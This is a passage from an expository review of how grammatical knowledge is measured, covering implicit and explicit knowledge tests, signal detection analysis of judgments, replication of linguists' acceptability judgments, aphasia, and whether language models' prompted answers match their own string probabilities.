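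Suzuki concluded that timed tests measure automatized explicit knowledge and that his three newer tasks measure implicit knowledge. However, results from the newer tasks did not agree very well overall, and agreed acceptably only among learners who had lived in Japan for longer. Perhaps implicit knowledge takes years of exposure to develop, and the other learners had too little to measure. But the analysis worked in only one part of a sample of 100, so it needs to be confirmed with a new sample.

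A 2017 study by Vafaee, Suzuki and Kachinske supports the same conclusion. Vafaee and Kachinske write that the researchers compared 20 models and preferred one with two factors. Timed judgments, untimed judgments and the metalinguistic test formed one factor, and self-paced reading and word monitoring formed the other. The factors correlated at only 0.26, not significantly different from zero. This separation is much clearer than in the earlier studies, and it puts timed judgments on the explicit side.

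### Reliability of reaction times

Reaction-time tests have a weakness of their own. To measure sensitivity to errors, researchers subtract each person's time on correct sentences from the time on incorrect ones. Most of what makes one person slower than another is the same for both, so the subtraction removes it. The random error in the two times remains. If the times are equally reliable and vary equally between people, the reliability of the difference is:

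reliability of difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Here *r* is the reliability of each time and *c* is the correlation between the two times. If each time has an excellent reliability of 0.90 and the correlation is 0.80, the slowdown has a reliability of only 0.50. If the correlation is 0.85, the slowdown's reliability falls to 0.33.

An experiment can still find a clear average slowdown in a group despite this kind of noise, because the errors cancel out. But the noise makes it hard to tell which learners are more sensitive than others, and factor analysis depends on those differences. Even if slowdowns and judgments reflected exactly the same knowledge, their expected correlation would be only 0.63 if the slowdown measure had a reliability of 0.50 and the judgment test 0.80. Someone who expected a perfect correlation might wrongly conclude that there were two kinds of knowledge.

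Factor analysis should reduce this problem because it uses only what several tests have in common, but the tests need to have enough in common. Godfroid and Kim, in *The Contributions of Implicit-Statistical Learning Aptitude to Implicit Second-Language Knowledge*, point out that in a 2017 study by Suzuki and DeKeyser, none of the three reaction-time measures loaded significantly on the implicit factor they were supposed to define. A factor like that could correlate weakly with anything. The two reaction-time tests in the 20-model study also share a method, so what they have in common may reflect how people respond to odd sentences while pressing buttons as much as it reflects implicit grammar.

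### Learning ability as an independent check

Godfroid and Kim (2021) reasoned that if a language test measures implicit knowledge, people who are good at learning patterns without trying should do well on it. They gave 131 advanced learners of English at an American university nine grammar tests, including all the main types from the earlier studies, and four tests of learning ability.

In one of the four tasks, a circle on the screen turns black and participants press the matching key as fast as they can. The circle's position follows a repeating pattern on every second trial and is random on the others. People who learn the pattern speed up more on the predictable trials than on the random ones. The ability to learn the pattern predicted learners' scores on timed language tests that count correct answers, but not their results on the reaction-time tests. This favours Ellis over his critics,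 because timed tests should not depend on this ability if they measure only practised explicit rules.

The individual correlations are less consistent. Scores on the circle task correlated positively with word monitoring (0.34), as Suzuki's view would predict. But learners who were better at picking up visual patterns in another of the four tests were less sensitive to errors in word monitoring (−0.34), which there is no good reason to expect. The four tests of learning ability also correlated only weakly with one another, apart from the visual and auditory pattern tests (0.49). They probably do not measure a single ability, so none of them is a reliable standard for deciding which language tests are implicit.

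Godfroid and Kim also compared a model with two kinds of knowledge, implicit and explicit, with one that added automatized explicit knowledge as a third. Both models fit the data well, and the simpler one had a slight advantage. After more than fifteen years of such studies, it is still unclear what timed judgments measure. The tests clearly measure more than one thing, but researchers have not shown that awareness distinguishes those things.

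### Separating sensitivity from bias

Factor analysis starts from people's scores and does not model how they arrived at each answer. A yes-or-no judgment depends on how well a person can tell good sentences from bad ones and on how bad a sentence has to seem before she rejects it. Someone who accepts nearly everything will miss many errors that she could have caught. This kind of response bias is common in people and in language models that answer yes-or-no questions.

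Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each sentence produces some impression of how good it is. Good sentences make a better impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some bad sentences seem better than some good ones. The person sets a threshold and accepts every sentence above it. The measure d′ is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad sentences, in standard deviations. At 0 the person cannot tell them apart, and at 3 she makes few mistakes. The formula is:

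d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*H* is the proportion of good sentences the person accepts, and *F* is the proportion of bad ones. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who lowers her threshold accepts more sentences of both types, so *z(H)* and *z(F)* rise together and d′ stays the same.

The threshold has its own measure:

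c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A value of 0 means no bias. A negative value means that the person leans towards accepting sentences.

### The Spanish learners

In Tokowicz and MacWhinney's Spanish study, which reported near-chance judgments alongside clear brain responses, the learners accepted 80.33% of the good sentences and 48.08% of the bad ones. Accepting almost half the errors looks like guessing. But someone who was only guessing would accept good and bad sentences equally often, and these learners accepted far more of the good ones:

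d′ = z(0.8033) − z(0.4808) = 0.85 − (−0.05) = 0.90

Their bias was −½ × (0.85 − 0.05), or −0.40, a clear leaning towards "yes". An unbiased person with the same d′ would have accepted about 67% of the good sentences and 33% of the bad ones. They accepted 48% of the bad sentences, so the bias accounts for about 15 of those 48 percentage points.

The learners' judgments therefore carried a fair amount of information, so the study does not show brain responses sensitive to Spanish grammar in people whose answers were uninformative. Gender agreement is a partial exception. Accuracy there was 57.88%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4 if the bias was the same as for the sentences as a whole. That is a weak but nonzero ability to tell correct from incorrect agreement, compared with a robust brain response to gender errors.

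### The distracted readers

The people in the tone experiment had the opposite bias. With an early tone, they rejected 51% of the sentences with errors and only 6% of the correct ones. Here it is simpler to let *H* and *F* be the proportions of bad and good sentences that people rejected:

d′ = z(0.51) − z(0.06) = 0.03 − (−1.55) = 1.58

Batterink and Neville report the same d′, rounded to 1.6. The bias is 0.76, and with *H* and *F* defined this way, a positive value means a reluctance to reject sentences. An unbiased person with the same d′ would have rejected about 79% of the errors, but also 21% of the correct sentences. By this estimate, more than half of the "undetected" errors seemed bad enough that an unbiased judge would have rejected them. Some of these readers may have half noticed that something was wrong and decided to accept the sentence anyway.

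These figures are approximate because they come from group averages. The *z* function is nonlinear, so a d′ calculated from average rates is not the same as the average of individual d′ values. For the late tone, the group figures of 89% and 6% give a d′ of 2.8, whereas Batterink and Neville report 3.0. The formula also assumes that impressions of good and bad sentences vary equally, which may not be true.

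Signal detection theory does not fully explain the results, though. If undetected errors were just weaker versions of detected ones, the brain's responses to them should have been weaker too. The late positive wave was missing, which fits this account, but the early negative wave was, if anything, larger after undetected errors than after detected ones with the same early tone (p = 0.087). An early process seems to register the error, and whether people reject the sentence depends mostly on something that happens later. The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that people had no sense of an error at all.

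### The French words

Bias cannot explain the French vocabulary result. After 14 hours of class, the students tended to answer "yes", but their d′ was zero, so changing their threshold would not have improved their answers. Their N400 difference is therefore still the best evidence of a brain response without any matching judgment.

Hours of class correlated strongly with the N400 difference but almost not at all with d′. When a whole class is at chance, the differences between students' scores are mostly noise, so they cannot correlate strongly with anything. The low correlation therefore follows from the zero d′ and is not separate evidence for hidden knowledge.

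### Testing awareness directly

A high d′ shows that people's answers carry information, but not whether people know they have that information. *Measuring implicit and explicit knowledge in second language research* (Rebuschat, 2013) reviews three ways to find out. Researchers can ask people afterwards what they noticed, compare a direct test of the knowledge with an indirect one, or ask people about each answer as they give it.

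The simplest method is to ask people afterwards what they were aware of, but this often underestimates their awareness because some cannot put it into words. Loschky and Harrington (2013), in *A Cognitive Neuroscientific Approach to Studying the Role of Awareness*, point out that the result also depends on how the researcher interprets the answer, and that even trained linguists often disagree about how to state a grammatical rule correctly.

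The method has also produced conflicting results. In 2005 John Williams taught people combinations of modifiers and nouns from an artificial language. Those who reported no awareness of the underlying pattern still did better than chance on a later test. In 2010 Mika Hama and Ronald Leow asked people to report their thoughts during training instead of only afterwards. In their study, only people who could put some of the pattern into words did better than chance. The results may differ because people forget what they noticed by the end of an experiment, or because thinking aloud makes them look for patterns they would otherwise have ignored.

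### How a weak test creates a false dissociation

In an influential 1994 review, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that most claims of unconscious learning failed one of two conditions. A test of awareness must cover the information people actually used, and it must be as sensitive as the test that revealed the learning.

Reber's experiments with letter strings arguably fail the first condition. If his participants sorted new strings by remembering pairs of letters, they may have been fully aware of those pairs, but a question about the rules would not have revealed that knowledge. Similarly, a learner of French may consciously know that *tu adores* is right and *tu adorez* is wrong, and still fail a test that asks her to explain verb agreement.

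The second condition is statistical. Suppose people take an awareness test of ten yes-or-no questions, and each is aware enough to get 70% right on average. By bad luck, about 15% of them will get five or fewer right, which is no better than guessing. A researcher who selects these people as the "unaware" group and gives them another test will find they do better than chance. The short, noisy awareness test alone creates this apparent unconscious knowledge, by misclassifying aware people as unaware.

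Batterink and Neville selected sentences in much the same way, using a single yes-or-no answer. A sensitive awareness test would have asked people how confident they were, or let them rate sentences on a scale. If people had rated the undetected errors slightly lower than the correct sentences, that would have shown they had some awareness of the errors.

### Knowing that a string is right and knowing why

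In 2005 the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Ryan Scott described what people are aware of more precisely by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Judgment knowledge is knowing that a particular string is grammatical, and structural knowledge is knowing what makes it grammatical. Either can be conscious or unconscious.

To test which knowledge is conscious, researchers ask people after each answer whether they guessed, had an intuition, used a rule or relied on memory. Someone who answers correctly by intuition knows that the string is right but not why, so her judgment knowledge is conscious but her structural knowledge is not. If people do better than chance even on the answers they call guesses, neither kind of knowledge appears to be conscious. The method doesn't require people to state rules, but it can still be biased, because a cautious person may say "guess" when she has a slight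 feeling that the string is right.

Native speakers' acceptability judgments are normally like the intuitive answers, in that speakers consciously judge the sentence using implicit knowledge of the rule. Most of what linguists call implicit knowledge is of this type, and judgments are a good way to study it. The ERP studies raise the stronger possibility that people can register an error without any conscious sense that the sentence is wrong.

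Ellis had asked similar questions in his untimed test, where learners reported for each sentence whether they had used a rule or gone by feel, and how certain they were. Learners who more often reported using rules did better on the ungrammatical sentences (a correlation of 0.32) and on the metalinguistic test (0.37), but not on the imitation test (−0.03) or the narrative test (0.03). This pattern supports his two factors better than the factor analysis alone does.

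Ellis found that greater use of rules went with greater certainty for 55 of the 68 sentences. He had predicted the opposite, that learners would be surer of answers they gave by feel, because explicit knowledge is often patchy. Learners seem to trust a rule they remember more than a feeling they cannot explain. This could be partly why beginners sometimes accept a sentence that struck them as odd, since they know no rule to support the feeling.

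### How much of the dissociation survives

People can use rules they cannot state, and better questions or a correction for bias would not change that. But this is a gap between knowledge and explanation, so it gives no reason to distrust native speakers when they say that a sentence sounds wrong.

There is also good evidence that learners can know a rule without being able to use it in time. In *How Explicit Knowledge Affects Online L2 Processing*, Andringa and Curcic taught 51 Dutch speakers a small new language in which a preposition comes before a verb's object if the object is animate. All of them heard examples, and 26 also received a brief explanation of the rule. The explanation improved learners' judgments of spoken sentences, but their eye movements showed that they did not use the preposition to predict which object was coming next. Because the researchers gave only some learners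 the rule, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between tests. However, the lesson was short and prediction is a demanding task. The explanation also had some effect on eye movements, so knowing the rule and using it in time were not completely separate.

The evidence that people register errors their judgments miss entirely is much weaker. The Spanish learners' answers carried information, and the distracted readers were reluctant to reject sentences, so neither result clearly shows this. The remaining evidence is the French vocabulary result, the early brain response in the tone experiment, and the small response to adjectives that people reported not seeing. The French result may reflect faint familiarity with words rather than grammar, and the other two are brief responses that seem to come before any judgment.

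Some of these findings may reflect a single body of knowledge that online measures detect earlier or more finely. Silva, Inácio and colleagues (2017), in *Eye movements in implicit artificial grammar learning*, found that people's eye movements distinguished different types of letter sequence even when they weren't asked to judge the sequences. The difference was larger when they also had to classify them, which would be surprising if eye movements and judgments drew on completely separate knowledge. A yes-or-no answer can lose information that a rating scale or a choice between two sentences might partly recover.

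## Where stated judgments are reliable

The mismatches described so far mostly involve language learners, distracted listeners or sentences that mislead almost everyone. Linguists usually rely on a simpler kind of judgment, in which an attentive native speaker compares two similar sentences. Researchers have checked many of these judgments by testing the same sentences on large groups of ordinary speakers.

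### Retesting published judgments

The largest random sample comes from Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*. They took their sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of syntactic theory whose contributors rarely run experiments. They estimated that the issues from 2001 to 2010 contained about 1,743 suitable English examples. They randomly chose 150 sentences that the contributors had marked as bad or doubtful, and matched each with a similar sentence that was supposed to be better. Removing one duplicate pair left 149. They wrote eight versions of each pair with different words, so that a single odd phrase could not decide the result.

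They recruited 936 people online and divided them among three tasks. In the forced-choice task, people picked the better sentence of each pair. In the second task, they rated sentences one at a time from 1 to 7. In the third, called magnitude estimation, they gave each sentence any positive number, relative to a reference sentence set at 100. About 100 people judged each pair in each task.

In the forced-choice task, people significantly preferred the same sentence as the linguist in 141 of the 149 pairs (95%, with a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.6 percentage points). Other combinations of task and statistical test gave rates from 85% to 99%. The 99% rate comes from counting any difference in the expected direction, however small, and the 85% rate comes from applying a cautious statistical model to magnitude estimation.

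For two of the eight remaining pairs, people preferred the supposedly worse sentence in all three tasks. For example, a linguist had accepted "There is likely to appear a man" and rejected "There is likely a man to appear", but the participants preferred the second. For two other pairs, no task showed a reliable difference. One of these pairs was "What did you give to whom?" and the supposedly worse "To whom did you give what?"

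Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, had already tested all 469 American English examples from a popular textbook on 440 people and replicated at least 98% of the judgments. Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, later tested another 100 pairs from the same issues of *Linguistic Inquiry*. The expected preference was significant for 92 pairs in a rating task, 92 in a forced-choice task, and 89 in both. They excluded anyone who chose the "better" sentence less than 60% of the time, assuming such people were not doing the task. This removes people who click at random, but it also biases the result slightly towards the linguists' judgments.

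Sprouse and colleagues consider 95% high, partly because psychologists commonly accept a 5% risk of a false positive in a statistical test. Mahowald and colleagues object that such a test at least measures the effect, whereas an informal judgment involves no measurement. They also calculate that if 5% of judgments are doubtful, the average article, with 33 English examples, contains one or two doubtful ones.

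The rate may be lower for other languages. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, retested published judgments about Hebrew and Japanese, and roughly half did not replicate. They had picked judgments they found questionable, so their figure is not comparable with the 95% from a random sample. But it suggests that linguists who speak a language can often tell which of their colleagues' judgments need checking.

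Sprouse and colleagues point out that linguists and the public can also agree and both be wrong, because the same confusion could mislead both groups. For example, survey participants would probably rate "More people have been to Russia than I have" as acceptable, even though it has no coherent meaning.

A linguist had to notice a difference between two sentences before publishing it, so the journal sample leaves out any distinction that the brain registers but nobody notices. The high replication rates show that people usually agree about the differences they notice, but they don't measure how many differences go unnoticed.

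### Why comparing two sentences works better

Forced choice is usually the most sensitive of the common tasks. In *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, Almeida and Sprouse (2017) compared forced choice with rating scales, magnitude estimation and yes-or-no answers in samples of 5 to 100 people. Forced choice needed the fewest people to detect a difference.

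Signal detection theory explains part of the advantage. Someone who chooses between two sentences needs no threshold and only has to pick the one that makes the better impression, so a leaning towards "yes" has no effect. The expected proportions of correct answers are:

one sentence at a time, without bias: Φ(d′ / 2)

choice between two: Φ(d′ / √(2 × (1 − r)))

The function Φ is the inverse of *z* and turns a position on a bell curve into a proportion. The correlation *r* describes how closely the impressions of the two sentences vary together. The Spanish learners had a d′ of about 0.9, which gives 67% correct when judging single sentences. If the two impressions are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the same d′ gives 74% correct when choosing between two sentences.

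Matching the sentences helps further, because an unfamiliar name or an implausible story makes both versions sound worse and the comparison cancels it out. If *r* is 0.5, the expected score rises to 82%. Consistent with this, Marty, Chemla and Sprouse (2020) found in *The effect of three basic task features on the sensitivity of acceptability* that showing related sentences together improved sensitivity whatever response scale people used.

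Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, tested how stable each task's results are. They used one version of each of the 150 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry*. About 135 people did each task, spent a few minutes looking for differences between pictures, which made it harder to remember their answers, and then repeated the task. The researchers also gave each task to a new group of similar size. For each pair, they checked whether the answers showed a statistically reliable preference and whether that result changed the second time.

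| Task | Pairs with no reliable preference | Results that changed, same people | Results that changed, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between matched sentences | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Five-point rating scale | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Magnitude estimation, adjusted for how each person used the numbers | 35 | 15 | 21 |
| Choice between random sentences | 49 | 26 | 27 |

The tasks differed clearly in how many preferences they detected, but not significantly in how often results changed. No result switched from preferring one sentence to preferring the other. Choosing between random sentences was the least sensitive method in the table, which confirms that most of the benefit comes from matching the sentences rather than from having people choose between them.

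Matched choices, however, contradicted the linguists' judgments on 14 of the 150 pairs, while no other task did so on more than two. Most of these contradictions probably reflected real but tiny preferences that only the most sensitive task could detect. In some cases, seeing the sentences side by side may have changed what people attended to. People in the original group chose "There are leaves green" over "There are leaves burnt", although the tasks that showed the sentences separately favoured "burnt". Langsford and colleagues suggest that people noticed the one word that differed and chose the option that goes with leaves. Using several versions of each pair, as Sprouse and colleagues did, would protect against this.

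Choosing the better of two sentences also doesn't show whether both are terrible or both are fine. People have to rate each sentence separately to show that, and it is then harder to agree on which ratings count as acceptable. When Sprouse and colleagues looked for the cut-off on their rating scale that best separated the sentences linguists had accepted from those they had rejected, about 10% still fell on the wrong side. Some of that disagreement may come from the linguists, since one may label a sentence "bad" that another would label "doubtful".

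### How many judges, and how expert

Mahowald and colleagues argue that five people are often enough to confirm a judgment, provided that each sees a different version of the pair and all five agree. Unanimity among five strangers proves little on its own. If only 55% of the population preferred a sentence, five people would all choose it about 5% of the time. But published judgments are usually right, and the researchers used their own 100 experiments to estimate how strong a preference normally is. In their calculation, this background knowledge counts as about seven earlier answers, 5.9 in favour and 1.1 against. Adding five more in favour gives the expected share of people who prefer the sentence:

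(5.9 + 5) / (5.9 + 1.1 + 5) = 0.91

The 95% interval runs from 75% to 100%. Without the background knowledge, it would take 12 unanimous people to reach the same lower limit.

They checked the method by repeatedly drawing five answers from each of their experiments. About 54% of the draws were unanimous, and almost none of these pointed in the opposite direction from the full experiment. The method is suitable only when the linguist is already confident about the contrast. Ranking many sentences takes more people. In Langsford and colleagues' study, reliability levelled off at about 100 participants, or roughly 13 responses per sentence.

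Adding judges improves accuracy only if their errors differ. If each person picks the better sentence 74% of the time and they err independently, the majority in a group of five will be right 89% of the time, and in a group of 25 more than 99%. If most people fall for the same illusion, the majority will be wrong more often in a larger group.

The effect of linguistic training is less clear. Some critics worry that linguists' theories bias their judgments. The linguist Frederick Newmeyer argued that training may instead help them ignore distractions such as an implausible meaning or a rare word. The retests suggest that neither effect changes the judgment on most published English contrasts. Langsford and colleagues also cite work by Culbertson and Gross in which linguists and non-linguists largely agreed. For the few disputed pairs, the linguists may be biased, or ordinary readers may have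 misunderstood a sentence because they did not know the intended intonation. When Sprouse and colleagues published their study, they knew of no experiments that had settled which explanation was correct.

### Agrammatic aphasia

Some people with brain damage can judge sentences much better than they can use them. People with agrammatic aphasia speak slowly and with effort, in short strings of words that often lack articles, verb endings and auxiliaries. Many also have trouble understanding sentences when the meanings of the words don't show who did what. They may understand "The apple was eaten by the girl", because only the girl can eat, but take "The boy was kissed by the girl" to mean that the boy kissed the girl. By about 1980, many researchers had concluded that these patients had lost their knowledge of syntax.

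In 1983 Marcia Linebarger, Myrna Schwartz and Eleanor Saffran tested this by asking four such patients to judge spoken sentences. The sentences covered ten kinds of grammatical error, and the scoring, like d′, allowed for response bias. The patients did well on most kinds. For example, they could tell that "How many did you see birds in the park?" is wrong, although they could not have produced the correct version in conversation. They did much worse when they had to match a pronoun to an earlier noun, as in "The little boy fell down, didn't it?"

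The result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of syntax. Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran suggested that the patients could still work out much of a sentence's structure but could not use it to understand the meaning. Another possibility is that understanding a sentence takes more mental effort than checking its form, and the patients had too little capacity left for both. Dick, Utman and colleagues found that healthy people make similar comprehension errors when listening conditions are difficult, which supports the idea that effort matters.

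Other patients show a similar split on a smaller scale. English speakers can use an article to tell a common noun from a name, as in "a rose" and "Rose". In *Proper and common nouns*, Grossman (1986) found that agrammatic patients could make this distinction as long as they kept track of whether an article was there. They had more trouble using articles to build or interpret whole phrases.

These patients' judgments were often better evidence of what they knew than their speech or comprehension was. This counts against the view that speaking and understanding draw on implicit knowledge directly, while judgments are only a less accurate report of it. If that view were right, damage that severely disrupts speech and comprehension should disrupt judgments at least as much.

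The patients most likely relied on some of the same implicit knowledge that healthy speakers use, not on a separate store of explicit rules, and the damage most likely affected other steps needed for speaking and understanding. They had to process the sentences to notice the errors, and the task did not require them to state a rule. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) compare acceptability to brightness or pain, which people perceive directly but researchers can study only through reports and other indirect measures. These reports can be inaccurate, but people can sometimes still give them when they can no longer use the same knowledge in other ways.

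The patients with Wernicke's aphasia showed roughly the reverse pattern. They recognised words faster after related ones but failed to judge whether words were related. The two findings suggest that the best test of what patients know depends on which abilities the damage has spared, although they are not a proper double dissociation, because one concerns grammar and the other word meanings.

### When to trust a verdict

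Judgments have been most reliable when many native speakers compare two short sentences that differ clearly in one respect. The evidence that short sentences help is mostly indirect, because the retests did not examine length separately. It comes from long sentences like the one about the apartment and the maid, where readers fail to notice that a verb is missing.

Many of the dissociations fall outside these conditions. The Spanish learners and the students of French were beginners, and the Chinese speakers who rejected singular "they" were also judging a second language. The people in the tone experiment were native speakers, but they were distracted and judged each sentence alone. Readers of the hidden adjectives could not judge the errors because they never consciously saw them.

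Agreement attraction is a harder case, since native speakers sometimes miss the error in "The key to the cabinets were on the table" even though the sentence is short. Putting it next to the version with "was" should help, because the comparison draws attention to the verb. The sentence about Russia is also short, but it has no obvious correct version to compare it with.

The Philadelphians who used "anymore" while denying that they did were native speakers of the dialect, and the sentences were short. They probably misunderstood what the question was about. Thiberge and Hemforth (2025) studied a similar problem in France in *Good French isn't always best*. To ask "When will you arrive?", French speakers can use the informal *Tu arriveras quand ?*, with the question word at the end, or *Quand arriveras-tu ?*, with the subject and verb inverted. By about 2000, the informal pattern made up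 more than half of the questions in recordings and inversion less than a tenth, yet school grammars treat inversion as the standard form.

In three experiments, Thiberge and Hemforth found that French speakers know both which questions count as good French and which suit everyday conversation. The speakers could express this difference when they rated the questions on two separate scales, but not on a single scale of acceptability.

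## Language models: sentence probabilities against answers to questions

Psychologists have to infer a person's implicit knowledge from reading times, brain waves or choices of sentence structure. Researchers can read a language model's string probabilities directly, as long as the developer gives them access. These probabilities are exact, without the random error that makes a single reading time or brain response hard to interpret. Researchers can then ask the model about the same sentences and check whether its answers agree with the probabilities.

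### Early results

Hu and Levy made this comparison in six models available in 2023, three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Their four tasks were progressively less like predicting the next word, which is what language models are trained to do. In the first task, the model supplied the last word of a sentence such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". In the second, it chose between two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two used minimal pairs. In the third task, the model judged each sentence separately, and in the fourth, it saw both and chose the better one.

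Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every comparison, and the few exceptions came from the two tasks about single words. The correlation between direct and prompted preferences weakened as the tasks became less like word prediction, and when the question put more text between the sentence and the place for the answer. Like people, models that scored above chance did better when they chose between two sentences than when they judged them one at a time. Worked examples might have improved the answers, but Hu and Levy put none in their prompts. They concluded that a model can give a wrong answer about a sentence even though it has learned the grammar.

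In the same year, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked 80 people, ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 whether single sentences were grammatical. They summarise the results in a later article, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). The models tended to answer "yes" whether or not a sentence was grammatical, and people were much better at spotting the ungrammatical ones. The two versions of GPT-3 were right only 59% and 56% of the time. People mostly gave the same answer when they saw a sentence again, while the models often changed theirs.

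A bias towards answering "yes" can hide what a model has learned, just as it partly hid what the learners of Spanish knew. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 95% probability after a good sentence and an 80% probability after a bad one. It will usually accept both, but the difference shows that it distinguishes them. Random sampling may also explain some of the inconsistency in models' answers. Chatbots usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so a model that gives "yes" a 60% probability will often answer "no" when asked again.

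In 2024 Jennifer Hu and four colleagues built minimal pairs from the same materials and compared their string probabilities. The models made almost no errors by this measure. Leivada and colleagues objected that the people in the original study had judged sentences one at a time. They searched for the single probability cut-off that best separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly for the two versions of GPT-3, about the same accuracy as the prompted answers. The figures ranged from 55% to 61% for 13 other models and two sets of sentences.

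These low figures are weak evidence against string probability as a measure of grammar. A sentence's length and message also affect its probability, and they vary much more across a whole set of sentences than within a minimal pair. A single probability cut-off would therefore work badly even for a model that had learned the grammar perfectly. Hu and colleagues warn that this variation makes loosely matched comparisons underestimate a model's grammatical knowledge.

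### Task demands

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, such as having to say a new word aloud in the "wug" task. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that these demands would affect weak models more than strong ones, much as they affect younger children more than older ones.

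Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and inspect, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. For each minimal pair, they compared the two string probabilities and also asked the model which sentence was "more grammatically correct". They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the sentences, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

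Probabilities generally gave better results than prompted answers, and the gap was smaller in larger models. For grammar, the relationship between the gap and model size was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, the gap hardly changed because the prompted answers stayed close to chance at every size tested. The evidence was stronger for word prediction (p = 0.005).

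Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training. Its direct word predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, while its answers to questions about the next word improved more steadily. Someone who relied on the questions would have concluded that the model learned to predict words later than it did.

Task demands also mattered outside language. In number puzzles, models did better when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of a few listed answers than when the model had to write the answer. This gap was again larger for smaller models. On trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, the gap was not significantly related to model size.

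### Larger models do better when asked

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) found that the advantage of probabilities disappeared in the larger models they tested. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Their 1,048 minimal pairs included 378 from the *Linguistic Inquiry* examples that researchers had retested on ordinary speakers. They asked the models about each pair in eight ways, some showing both sentences and some only one at a time.

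Every model did better than chance, whether tested by sentence probabilities or by answers to questions. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested by probabilities, and those with at least 70 billion did better when tested by answers. The larger models could evidently understand the questions, so misunderstanding does not explain any remaining disagreement between their answers and their probabilities.

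There was plenty of disagreement. Song and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two methods would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The average was about 0.25. Suppose each method is right on 90% of the pairs. They would agree on 82% even if their errors were unrelated, because both are usually right. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on only 86.5%, so when one method gets a pair wrong, the other would get it right about two thirds of the time.

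### The self-access test

Weak agreement between a model's answers and its sentence probabilities does not show where the answers come from. The model might use those probabilities but introduce errors while answering, or it might rely on something else it learned in training, such as descriptions of English in grammar books and on websites. Either source would make its answers correlate with its probabilities, because both contain information about the same language.

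Song and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these possibilities. For each minimal pair, they calculated how strongly a model preferred one sentence by each method:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

prompted preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

In the second formula, "1" and "2" are the possible answers to a question about which sentence is better. The researchers asked the question with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, keeping track of which number stood for which sentence.

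They then correlated the prompted preferences of one model, A, with the direct preferences of every model, including A. If A uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's.

But a better match is not enough by itself. Models that learned from different text will have different probabilities, so A's answers could fit its own probabilities better simply because both came from the same text. The fair comparison is with a model almost identical to A. If A's answers fit that model's probabilities just as well, they give no sign that A observed something about itself that others could not.

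The most closely related models were versions of OLMo-2 that started training from different random numbers. Next came a base model and its version with further training to follow instructions, then other models from the same family, and finally unrelated models. Song and colleagues also measured how similar the models were by correlating their direct preferences. They restricted the analysis to 294 pairs on which the models disagreed at least a little, because nearly identical answers leave nothing to compare.

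The models' answers were not specially connected to their own sentence probabilities. The average correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. It was not significantly higher within a model than between near-twins, differently trained versions or members of the same family. It was significantly lower only between unrelated models, and by just 0.03. Once the researchers allowed for the measured similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. Analyzing only the largest models led to the same conclusion.

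Judging grammar might be too complicated a test, so Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with simple word prediction. They used four sets of 1,000 items, including strings of random words, which have no correct continuation. On ordinary text, two models can agree because both predict the correct word, and the random strings rule this out. The models still showed no special access to their own predictions.

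The test is less conclusive for large models than for small ones. The near-twins had only 7 or 13 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. The largest models had no near-twins, and the closest available comparison was a version with different further training. The low correlations also make a small advantage hard to detect. Song and colleagues accept that larger or closed models might behave differently.

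Felix Binder and colleagues earlier reported that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could. They first trained the models to make such predictions and did not compare near-identical models, so their result does not contradict the finding about grammar. But it leaves open whether training could give a model the access that the models in the grammar study seem to lack.

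### Results from 2026

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 newer open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 35 billion parameters. The test sentences differed in which word was emphasized. "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" means she did nothing else yesterday, while "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" means she did not swim on other days. Both are good sentences, so the models had to choose the one that fitted the context. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a better answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?" than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator".

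Pasternak wrote 282 sentence pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. String probabilities were more accurate than chance in every model and more accurate than prompted answers in the smaller ones. For some larger models, however, asking them to choose between the two sentences gave much more accurate results than comparing probabilities. The most accurate model was the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one wording of the question and 91.7% with another.

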